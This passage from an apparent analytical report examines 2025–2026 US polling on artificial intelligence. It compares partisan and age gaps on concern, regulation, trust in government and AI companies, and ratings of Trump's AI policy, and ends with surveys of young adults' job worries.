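The age pattern on this question is even less settled. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, though the story gives no figures. YouGov had found the reverse in May, when 64% of young adults and 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, and Pew's February survey had found almost no difference by age. AP-NORC and Pew recruit people at random, which is a much more reliable way to survey young adults. Based on those two polls, the most likely explanation is that the age groups were about equally concerned in early 2026 and that young adults have since become more concerned than older people, in line with the rise in their general concern.

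### Party compared with age

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a randomly recruited panel about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, when it interviewed 1,320 adults. Age and party differences can therefore be compared within a single sample. The party groups appear to include people who only lean toward a party, since just 157 respondents were counted as independents. The table gives percentages from the summer survey, and its first seven rows show the share expecting AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

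| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | 18–29 | 65 and over | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad for the US | 41 | 36 | 5 | 47 | 30 | 17 |
| Bad for jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| Bad for the environment | 58 | 37 | 21 | 67 | 35 | 32 |
| Bad for education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 | 51 | 29 | 22 |
| Bad for accuracy of news online | 57 | 45 | 12 | 63 | 43 | 20 |
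| Bad for privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Bad for children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 69 | 54 | 15 | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 | 74 | 70 | 4 |

The margin of error is about 7.5 points for a party gap and 11.5 for an age gap, so several of these differences could be due to chance, including the 5-point party gap on the general question. As in Pew's survey, "not sure" answers from older people widen some of the age gaps. Leaving out the undecided cuts the age gap on the environment from 32 points to about 25.

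Even so, on most questions about what AI will do, answers differ by age at least as much as by party. The clear exception is regulation, where the party gap is 22 points and the age gap is 4. People answering that question are judging the Trump administration's record, so a Democrat who thinks the government has done too little about almost everything will naturally say the same about AI.

Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally often. In the summer survey, 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans had used it almost every day in the past month, and about a fifth of each had never used it. Differences in use therefore don't explain why Democrats are more worried about AI.

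### Are both parties worried?

Three separate claims about the parties often appear together: that both are worried about AI, that they have swapped places on which is more worried, and that AI has become a polarised issue. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

The best-supported claim is that both parties are worried about AI. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans think AI is moving too fast, that the government has done too little to regulate it, and that it will damage privacy and children's safety. Republican majorities on these questions range from 54% to 68%. But Pew found only half of each party more concerned than excited in 2025, and in Annenberg's summer survey neither party had a majority expecting AI to be bad for the country. About a third of each party expected equal good and bad effects.

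Tech Brew lists other research that found similar agreement between the parties, including a University of Maryland survey and a YouGov poll for the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In a Fox News poll of voters, Democrats, Republicans and independents were nearly the same in how many expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at more than 4 in 10 of each group. Answers differed much more by age, with 54% of voters under 30 and 33% of those aged 65 and over expecting a wider gap.

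### Have the parties swapped places?

To show that the parties have swapped places, the same question must be asked at two dates, with one party clearly ahead at the first and the other clearly ahead at the second. In Pew's series on concern about AI, Republicans were ahead in 2023 and the parties were level in 2025. The polls in which Democrats lead in 2026 come from other organisations and use different questions, so they can't be combined with Pew's series to show a swap. A swap on Pew's question may well have happened by now.

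YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried that AI could wipe out humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This is the closest the surveys come to a swap on worry, though the two groups began about level. In Pew's surveys, by contrast, Republicans accounted for most of the change between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is imperfect because YouGov's figures are for ideological groups, which overlap with the parties but don't match them exactly.

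Attitudes to AI companies follow a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally favourably in the 2024 Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, and that Republicans were more favourable by 2026. In the 2026 survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The comparison between the two years is more reliable than these answers, because people are poor judges of how their views have changed and the figure for Democrats is hard to reconcile with the other polls.

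The only real reversal between the parties is in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that Republicans were the more sceptical party in 2024 and Democrats were in 2026.

Democrats seem to have consistently wanted more regulation of AI than Republicans. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Governing (2023), a magazine about state and local government, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought that regulation of AI would go too far. That summer, Republicans were also 13 points more likely than Democrats to be worried about AI itself. Many Republicans evidently distrusted both the technology and the people who would regulate it.

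### Pace, safety rules and other policies

The parties' answers on policy depend a great deal on whether the question involves the people currently in power. Annenberg found the 22-point gap when it asked whether the government had done "(too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. In a March 2026 survey by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or strict regulation that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk according to 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats.

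With perhaps 400 voters from each party, a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the poll shows no clear difference between the parties. This is striking because the question included two reasons for Republicans to prefer light rules, a dislike of regulation and rivalry with China. Nearly a quarter of all voters were unsure, so many of these opinions are probably not firmly held. But the comparison suggests that much of the gap on "too little" regulation reflects what people think of the Trump administration, and that the parties' views about rules for AI companies are closer together.

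AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI, and counted the answers "extremely" and "very" important. The results show where the parties agree and where they disagree.

| Aim | All adults choosing "extremely" or "very" important | Difference by party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping AI under human control | about 80% | Similar |
| Protecting US workers | about 80% | Similar |
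| Promoting technological innovation | about half | Similar |
| Competing with other countries, such as China | slightly under half | Republicans higher |
| Growing the US economy | a majority | Republicans higher |
| Minimising environmental harm | a majority | Democrats higher |

Republicans have long cared more about growth and Democrats more about the environment on almost any subject, and they differ in the same way on AI. The parties share the aims that are most specific to AI. However, respondents can call every aim very important, so their answers don't show which aims they would give up if control of AI meant slower growth.

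Safety standards seem to have even broader support. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This total gives a minimum for Republicans even without a party breakdown. If they made up 30% of the sample and the remaining 14% were all Republicans, more than half of Republicans would still be in favour. The true figure is presumably much higher, because the 14% must include some Democrats and independents.

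Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly" in a February survey and 16% were not sure. The "not sure" option accounts for some of the difference from the 71% YouGov found in May. A Fox News poll of registered voters found that about 6 in 10 thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to think so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want development slowed but not halted.

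### Is opinion on AI polarised?

An issue is polarised by party when the gap between the parties is large and their majorities are on opposite sides. If 80% of one party and 58% of the other support a policy, the issue isn't polarised despite the 22-point gap, because most members of both parties support it.

Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on climate change or abortion. In March 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party, told Pew that climate change was a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points. In Pew's April 2024 survey, 85% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, a gap of 44 points. In June 2025 the gap on Pew's question about AI was 1 point. The widest gap in the 2026 polls, YouGov's 24 points on very serious risks, is less than half as wide as Pew's on climate.

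Democrats and Republicans also mostly agree on whether AI will do more harm or good. Across two surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas. In 11 of them, more people in each party expected harm than benefit, though sometimes only slightly more. In medical research, 57% of each party expected a benefit. The parties' balance of opinion differed only on the effectiveness of government services, where 37% of Democrats expected harm and 18% a benefit, while 26% of Republicans expected harm and 31% a benefit. That Republican lead for benefit is within the margin of error. The parties probably differ here because the question concerns the government.

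Opinion sometimes shifts in the same direction in both parties. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. On polarised issues, by contrast, a campaign by one side tends to harden the other against it.

Voters also do not seem to regard AI as either party's issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more.

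The best evidence of a growing divide is YouGov's question about the end of humanity, where a 3-point difference grew to 17 points because only liberals' answers changed. If AP-NORC's result on pace reflects a real change among Republicans since May, the parties are also separating on the question that politicians have argued about most. Opinion on AI now leans by party, but it isn't polarised in the way that opinion on climate change is. The lean is recent enough that it could grow quickly or disappear with a change of president.

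### Divisions within the parties

Republicans are more divided than Democrats. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 31% thought it had done about the right amount and 9% too much. Among Democrats the shares were 80%, 12% and 8%. On AP-NORC's question about pace, Republicans were almost evenly split.

This looks like the split that journalists describe among Republican politicians. Tech Brew, citing *Transformer*, reports a growing rift between the party's populists and its supporters of the technology industry. It also notes that 99 senators voted in the summer of 2025 to reject a moratorium on state regulation of AI, so Republican voters were not getting a single clear cue from their party. No poll here separates Republicans into these two groups, so the 31% who approve of the current amount of regulation could be enthusiasts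 for AI or people who approve of whatever Trump does.

Views of AI among the public as a whole also differ by education and income. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) found that 46% of college graduates thought AI did more to help than hurt doctors in caring for patients, compared with 32% of people with less education. In YouGov's May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs their families rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Neither pollster reported these differences within each party, so the published results don't show whether working-class Republicans see AI differently from wealthy ones.

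The same goes for young Republicans, the group that matters most for explaining the 2024 and 2026 elections. Annenberg interviewed 213 young adults in the summer of 2026. If 80 of them were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be about 14 points, large enough to hide almost any difference from older Republicans.

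## Polls on who should be trusted with AI

Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party less confident that the government could regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues also asked a similar question about companies. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence, counting people who lean toward a party as part of it.

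| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54 | 70 | 62 |
| | 2026 | 74 | 61 | 67 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 65 | 53 | 59 |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful about the government than Democrats were in 2024, and 13 points less doubtful in 2026. This 29-point swing, which probably has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, is about twice as large as the 14-point swing on Pew's question about concern and excitement between 2023 and 2025. Among all adults, the share who were doubtful rose by only 5 points because the parties moved in opposite directions.

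People changing parties can't account for much of this. Even if everyone who was a Democrat in 2024 kept the same opinion and every newcomer had no confidence in the government, newcomers would have to make up 43% of the party by 2026 to raise the Democratic figure from 54% to 74%. That is far more turnover than a party sees in two years. Most of the change must have come from people who stayed Democrats and were thinking of a different government when they answered.

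The swing on companies was 13 points, less than half as large. Companies aren't elected, so a change of president should affect trust in them less. It still seems to have had some effect, perhaps because technology executives had become visibly friendly with the new president.

People can also report "little or no confidence" for opposite reasons. A Republican in 2024 might have doubted the government for fear of clumsy, heavy rules, while a Democrat in 2026 might doubt it for fear of no rules at all. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May 2026 asked more specifically whether government policy would make sure that AI is used appropriately. Two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Majorities of every age group held that view, as did most Democrats and independents,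 while Republicans were divided.

### Trust in the US and the EU

In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop found that Democrats were more likely to trust the EU (54%) than the US (36%), while Republicans were more likely to trust the US (54%) than the EU (a third). Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the US, and about 21 points less likely to trust the EU.

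The parties mostly agreed on China, with 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats expressing distrust. So naming a government doesn't always divide the parties, but it does when one party sees that government as its own or as a model.

Pew's numbers fit two explanations. One is party loyalty, with Republicans trusting a government run by Trump and Democrats distrusting it. The other is that the parties want different kinds of regulation. Biden issued an order on AI safety in 2023 and the EU passed the world's most extensive AI law in 2024, so a Democrat who likes rules could consistently trust Biden's government and the EU but not Trump's. The survey's date slightly favours loyalty, since Trump had been back in office for only two months and had done little on AI beyond cancelling Biden's order. But for anyone paying attention, cancelling the order was a fairly clear sign of his approach to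 AI regulation.

### The same voters, with and without Trump's name

The clearest comparison comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page file of poll results that names no pollster or sponsor. The poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels on 15–16 September 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the methods of that advocacy group's own polls in almost the same words as this file, including an unusual detail about weighting respondents by whether they passed attention checks. But *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, has a very similar method note, so the wording may come from a shared template. Both groups, like many others, would have a reason to publicise a poll in which both parties' voters want AI to be safe.

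| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves of Trump's performance as president | 4 | 77 | 32 | 73 |
| Approves of his handling of AI policy | 4 | 40 | 15 | 36 |
| Disapproves of his handling of AI policy | 86 | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Thinks Trump puts innovation before safety | 63 | 42 | 60 | 21 |
| Personally puts safety before innovation | 80 | 73 | 77 | 7 |

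Republicans and Democrats were 36 points apart on approving of Trump's handling of AI and 7 points apart on putting safety first. With perhaps 350 voters from each party, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 8 points, so the parties may not differ on that question. The approval gap may understate the division over Trump, because 42% of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of his AI policy. The gap in disapproval was 68 points.

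Among Republicans, 73% want safety first and 42% think Trump wants innovation first, but as few as 15% may hold both views, and 18% disapprove of his policy. Most of the others who want safety first may believe that he agrees with them, or may not know his position. The figures therefore don't show that Republicans are excusing Trump for ignoring their wishes.

An anonymous poll is weak evidence on its own, but named pollsters have found similar attitudes to AI rules. A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In November 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters to choose between two worries about regulating AI, then between two worries about regulating business in general. Democrats and Republicans were 9 points apart on AI and at least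 34 apart on business. Republicans evidently don't extend their usual dislike of regulation to AI, at least in the abstract.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* contains a similar contrast. Researchers at the university found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest was another matter:

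| Confident in AI to act in the public interest | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 56 | 45 |
| Summer 2026 | 44 | 56 |

The parties swapped positions, as they did on Pew's question about the government, while the figure for all adults barely moved from 46%. A chatbot has no view of the public interest, so respondents may well have been rating whoever controls it. The survey is large (5,154 people in 2026), but it uses online volunteers and isn't weighted by party or past vote. Some of the change could therefore come from a different mix of people calling themselves Republicans, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 23-point swing in the same direction as Pew's.

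Republicans and Democrats can also split on questions that don't name anyone, as they did when AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI and Annenberg asked about the environment. This can happen when Trump has taken a side or the parties already disagree on the issue. Otherwise, their answers are usually within 10 points of each other.

### What party leaders did

Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety on the day he took office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which made American dominance in AI the goal. His administration's replacement policy, an action plan published that July, favoured fewer rules and faster construction of data centres.

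Not all congressional Republicans supported Trump's effort to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, 99 senators rejected a ban on such laws that had been part of his budget bill. In December, Trump tried again with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was among those who objected, and he pushed for state rules of his own.

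Democrats had no single position on AI either. In October 2025 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed what Anderson and Bishop describe as the first state law regulating chatbots, and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill about children's use of them. Nearly a year later, Rothschild still found the party's politicians "all over the map".

In early 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had refused to allow its products to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Washington Times (2026). The dispute gave Democrats an AI company to sympathise with and made it harder to see Trump as simply the industry's friend.

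The administration also wavered on safety, and by early May White House officials had announced that Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI systems before their release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked 750 Republican voters about this plan on 8–10 May, and 77% supported it. That is about the same as the 79% of Republicans who backed safety rules in Gallup's survey, which didn't mention Trump, although crediting the plan to him, as the ARI question did, might be expected to raise support. Measuring the effect of his name would require an experiment that asked random halves of a sample the same question with and without it.

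The argument intensified sharply in September 2026, when staff at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone and the company's head, Dario Amodei, was among those calling for a slowdown. Trump attacked the "doomers" online. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. On 29 September he hosted company leaders at a summit and argued that the industry should regulate itself. AI companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

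*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, covers a survey that began two days after the summit. In it, 59% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the summit and the renaming order. Voters are probably reacting more to a general impression that Trump likes AI and the people who build it than to any one decision.

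### Ratings of Trump's handling of AI

Five polls between July and November 2026 asked about Trump's record on AI. Four, including a July poll of voters by the news outlet Puck (2026), asked about approval. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) asked whether he had handled the issue well or poorly.

| Poll | When | Approves, or "well" | Disapproves, or "poorly" | Other or unsure |
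| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puck | July | 30 | 47 | 22 |
| UMass Poll | Published 14 September | 23 | 57 | 20 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 19 | 52 | 29 |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 33 | 52 | 15 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | November | 26 | 56 | 18 |

The November row comes from EconoTimes' account of the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In every poll, more people disapproved than approved, by between 17 and 34 points. Approval varies more than disapproval. One likely reason is that Trump's own voters are more likely to have no opinion. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were unsure, compared with 10% of Democrats, so a pollster who presses unsure people for an answer will mostly add to his approval. Navigator has the smallest unsure share and the highest approval, and the anonymous poll has the largest unsure share and the lowest approval.

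The table can't show whether Trump's rating on AI fell over the autumn. UMass Poll's own series is better for that because its surveys are comparable. The share who thought he had handled AI poorly rose 7 points between March and September. With 1,000 respondents each time and typical weighting, the margin of error for a change is about 5.4 points, so the rise is probably real, though his ratings on other subjects may have fallen too. Reuters/Ipsos also asked about Congress in October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations.

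In Navigator's polls, Republicans' net opinion of AI (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) rose from −1 in September to +15 at the start of October, after the summit. Among men aged 55 and over it rose from −10 to +12. The president's endorsement of AI on camera could explain the rise, but Republicans had stood at +17 in December 2025, so October was a return to about that level and September may be the outlier. If Navigator interviewed about 400 Republicans each time, the margin of error for the change in their net opinion is about 16 points, the same size as the rise. If it interviewed about 200 older men each time, the margin is about 23 points, slightly more than their 22-point rise.

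Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement differ from his other voters on AI, according to a reposted news story, *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Fifty-five per cent of MAGA voters thought the administration had done enough to ensure that the US leads on AI, against 43% of the others. MAGA voters split evenly between making AI safe and beating China to it, at 42% each, while 54% of other Trump voters chose safety. UMass Poll found that 25% of the strongest MAGA supporters would welcome a data centre nearby, against 18% of Republicans overall.

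In these polls, the MAGA base is the part of the Republican Party friendliest to AI, though populist Republicans who want to restrain the technology industry often claim to speak for it. This support makes more sense as loyalty to Trump than as a considered position on technology, and if so it may not outlast his presidency.

### Companies and the people who run them

The Washington Times reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris ranking was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in the ranking reported in May 2026. Republicans also scored Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok higher than Democrats did, by a growing margin. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said the AI firms had "all shifted to the right", with one exception.

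The exception was Anthropic, whose scores differed by 1 point between the parties. It was also better regarded, ranking 15th to OpenAI's 68th. Its quarrel with Trump probably helped close the partisan gap that other AI firms have, by making Republicans like it less and Democrats like it more. But Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so there are no earlier scores to show whether it ever had such a gap. The company may also be too little known for many people to have formed partisan views of it. Pew found in February that only 6% of adults used Claude.

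That last point applies even more to the people in charge. Navigator asked about four of them:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net among Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | 36 | 56 | +31 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 27 | 53 | −12 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 13 | 22 | not given |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 6 | 12 | not given |

Musk worked for Trump's government, and Republicans like him much more than other Americans do. Zuckerberg has also courted Trump but hasn't won Republicans over. Most people have no opinion of Altman and Amodei, who run the most prominent AI laboratories, since 65% weren't familiar with Altman and 83% weren't familiar with Amodei. Trump is the politician most people associate with AI, largely by default.

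Trust in businesses in general hasn't followed party lines so closely. In the Bentley University-Gallup survey, the share of Republicans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, though they were still the most trusting group. The share among all adults fell only 4 points. If Republicans made up between 30% and 45% of the sample, everybody else must have averaged between 20% and 24% in 2026, only 2 or 3 points lower than the year before.

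So the biggest fall was among the president's own party, the reverse of what party loyalty would produce. The fall is near the limit of what such a survey can detect (with 1,000 Republicans a year, the margin would be about 5 points), and it is compatible with Pew's finding that Republicans trusted AI companies more in 2026 than in 2024. Republicans could have warmed to the industry after the election and cooled again within the year. Respondents may also think of an employer or an insurance company when asked about "businesses", and of Musk when asked about "U.S. companies" that develop AI.

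Distrust of AI developers is more common among Democrats than Republicans, but many Republicans and independents share it. In Demand Progress' November 2025 poll, 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. In the CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies promoted AI to gain power and replace human workers, while smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and simplify everyday tasks.

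### Which party would handle AI better

Polls seem to differ on which party people trust more with AI. NBC News (2026) found the parties level in March. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a small Democratic lead in an April Fox News poll. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Within a week, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for the Democrats, though its public summary gives no figure. The remaining polls are AP-NORC's, from the end of September, and Navigator's, from October.

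| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both or unsure | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 19 | 20 | 61 | 49 |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51 | 46 | 3 | 53 |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40 | 42 | 18 | 49 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23 | 21 | 56 | 52 |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | 32 | 23 | 44 | 58 |

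The share of people who picked a party ranges from 39% to 97% across the polls, mostly because the answer options differed. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters "which party do you think would do a better job", offered "both about the same" as an answer, and let them volunteer that neither would be good. A third did so. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, so voters evidently had little encouragement to choose neither. Among voters who picked a party, the split between the parties is nearly the same in every poll except Navigator's.

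The margin of error for a lead is also wider than the one pollsters print for a single percentage. With D and R as the two parties' shares, and d and n as in the earlier formula, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × (D + R − (D − R)²) / n)

The margin of error on a party's lead grows as more respondents choose a party. With a design effect of 1.5 and 1,000 interviews, the margin is 4.7 points on NBC's 1-point Republican lead, 6.9 on the Times/Siena's 2-point Republican lead and 7.5 on Fox's 5-point Democratic lead. AP-NORC's sample was about twice as large, and the margin on its 2-point Democratic lead is about 3.4 points. These four polls are statistical ties. Only Navigator's 9-point Democratic lead is larger than its margin, which is 5.6 points.

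Navigator's wording should have helped the Democrats. It set them against "Trump and Republicans", while the other pollsters named only the parties, and a majority of the public disapproves of Trump's handling of AI. A Republican senator who wants strict rules counts in the party's favour only if people are thinking about the party rather than Trump. Navigator's progressive backers don't make its figures wrong, but Navigator did choose the wording. Interviewing right after the summit may also have mattered, though if the summit changed Republicans' view of AI, it improved it.

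The Rasmussen poll is harder to interpret. Rasmussen interviewed 1,074 likely voters by telephone and online on 16–17 and 20 September, days after the Times/Siena poll came out. Opinion could have changed between the two polls, but that is unlikely. Rasmussen's results have often been more favorable to Republicans than other pollsters', which makes a Democratic advantage there more surprising and more credible. But its midterm forecast at about the same time gave Democrats an 8-point lead, and a Democratic advantage on AI may simply reflect that general lead. Without the size of the advantage or the options that voters heard, the poll is not conclusive evidence against the other five.

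In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy by 7 points, immigration by 7 and the deficit by 10. Voters in NBC's March poll preferred a Democratic Congress by 50% to 44% but were evenly split on AI. AI was therefore a weak issue for Democrats relative to their overall standing in 2026, even though their voters were more worried about it and they were running against an unpopular president.

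Voters are also less likely to pick a party on AI than on other issues. When NBC offered voters the same options on both issues, 57% chose "both" or "neither" on AI, compared with 19% on the economy, where the parties tied at 40% each. In Navigator's poll, 44% had no preferred party on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on a range of issues. Respondents answered "about the same" most often on AI regulation, at 24% overall and 22% in each party.

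Opinion on who should be trusted with AI varies by age much more than the overall results show. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those aged 18 to 29. Even if the poll had only 150 young voters, the margin of error on the Democrats' lead among them would be about 17 points, so sampling error would not explain it. It is less clear whether that lead has anything to do with AI, since young voters were turning against Republicans on most issues that autumn.

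## Surveys of people under 30

National polls usually include too few young people to compare groups of them. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, for example, a gap between young Republicans and young Democrats would have had to reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. In a poll of 2,000 young people, a gap of about 8 points between the parties, or 6 points between men and women, would be enough.

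Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) has surveyed young Americans since 2000, now twice a year. Its autumn 2025 poll, reported in Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), asked a series of questions about AI. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports the autumn 2026 poll. Yale undergraduates run a similar poll, described in Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026). Talev's *Youth poll* (2026) reports a survey by the news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) is part of a series on Generation Z that Gallup runs with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology.

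| Poll | Interviews | Ages | Who could take part | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard IOP, autumn 2025 | 2,040 | 18–29 | Adults | 3–7 November 2025 |
| Gallup | More than 1,500 | 14–29 | Young people, including schoolchildren | February–March 2026 |
| Yale Youth Poll | 2,008 | 18–34 | Registered voters | 9–23 March 2026 |
| Axios and Generation Lab | 1,075 | 18–34 | Adults | 29 July–4 August 2026 |
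| Harvard IOP, autumn 2026 | 2,024 | 18–29 | Adults | 30 September–7 October 2026 |

The surveys in this table use different age ranges for young people, which together include both 14-year-old students and 34-year-old registered voters. The Yale survey covers only registered voters, whereas about a third of Harvard's respondents said they weren't registered or didn't know.

Harvard has the most dependable sample because it uses the polling company Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, which recruits people at random. Volunteers who claim to be under 30 are the least reliable respondents in online polls. Yale uses Verasight, which does not recruit all its respondents at random. Yale also understates its uncertainty. It gives margins of error of 1.4 points for all 3,429 voters it surveyed and 2.0 points for those under 35, but the standard formula gives 1.7 and 2.2 even before accounting for weighting. The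 real margins are probably between 2 and 3 points. Axios' stated margin of 3 points also doesn't account for weighting, and a margin nearer 4 is more realistic.

### Jobs and opportunities

In November 2025 Harvard asked young adults whether advances in AI would "create more opportunities for you or take away more opportunities from you". Of the respondents, 44% expected to lose opportunities, 14% expected to gain them, 17% expected no change and 23% didn't know.

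| Group | Take away | Create | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Women | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| College students | 45 | 16 | 29 |
| College graduates | 49 | 18 | 31 |
| Not in college, no degree | 42 | 11 | 31 |

In late 2025, at least, young adults who had no degree and weren't in college were as pessimistic about AI, on balance, as graduates. Graduates were more likely to expect losses, but also more likely to expect gains. This doesn't fit the common description of young adults' worry about AI as a graduate's complaint about vanishing office jobs.

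Young Democrats were more pessimistic than young Republicans, by 52% to 37%. The sample included about 570 Democrats and 510 Republicans, which gives the 15-point gap a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is statistically significant. Annenberg found a similar gap of 16 points among adults of all ages on whether AI would be bad for jobs. However, Harvard counts people who lean towards a party as independents, which tends to widen the gap, so young partisans may be slightly less divided than older ones.

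In Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), 59% of young adults saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, with 26% calling it a major threat and 33% a minor one. Another 23% saw no threat. More of them saw AI as a major threat than the other two listed, outsourcing (22%) and immigration (14%).

The party gap is much smaller on this question. AI was called a threat to their job prospects by 66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, a 7-point difference that is within the margin of error. Both breakdowns come from the same people in the same week, so the wording of the questions must explain the contrast. A young Republican who thinks he might lose one job to AI and get another with its help can call it a minor threat without saying that it will take away more opportunities than it creates. Answering the opportunities question requires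 weighing gains against losses, and Republicans seem to expect more gains. Independents, nearly half of the sample, must have been the least worried about their job prospects, at about 55%, since the overall figure was only 59%.

Harvard's respondents were also more likely to expect AI to make work less meaningful (41%) than more meaningful (14%). About half trusted AI to help with assignments at work or school, including 63% of college students, but only 18% trusted it to offer mental health support. Of all respondents, 35% used generative AI regularly.

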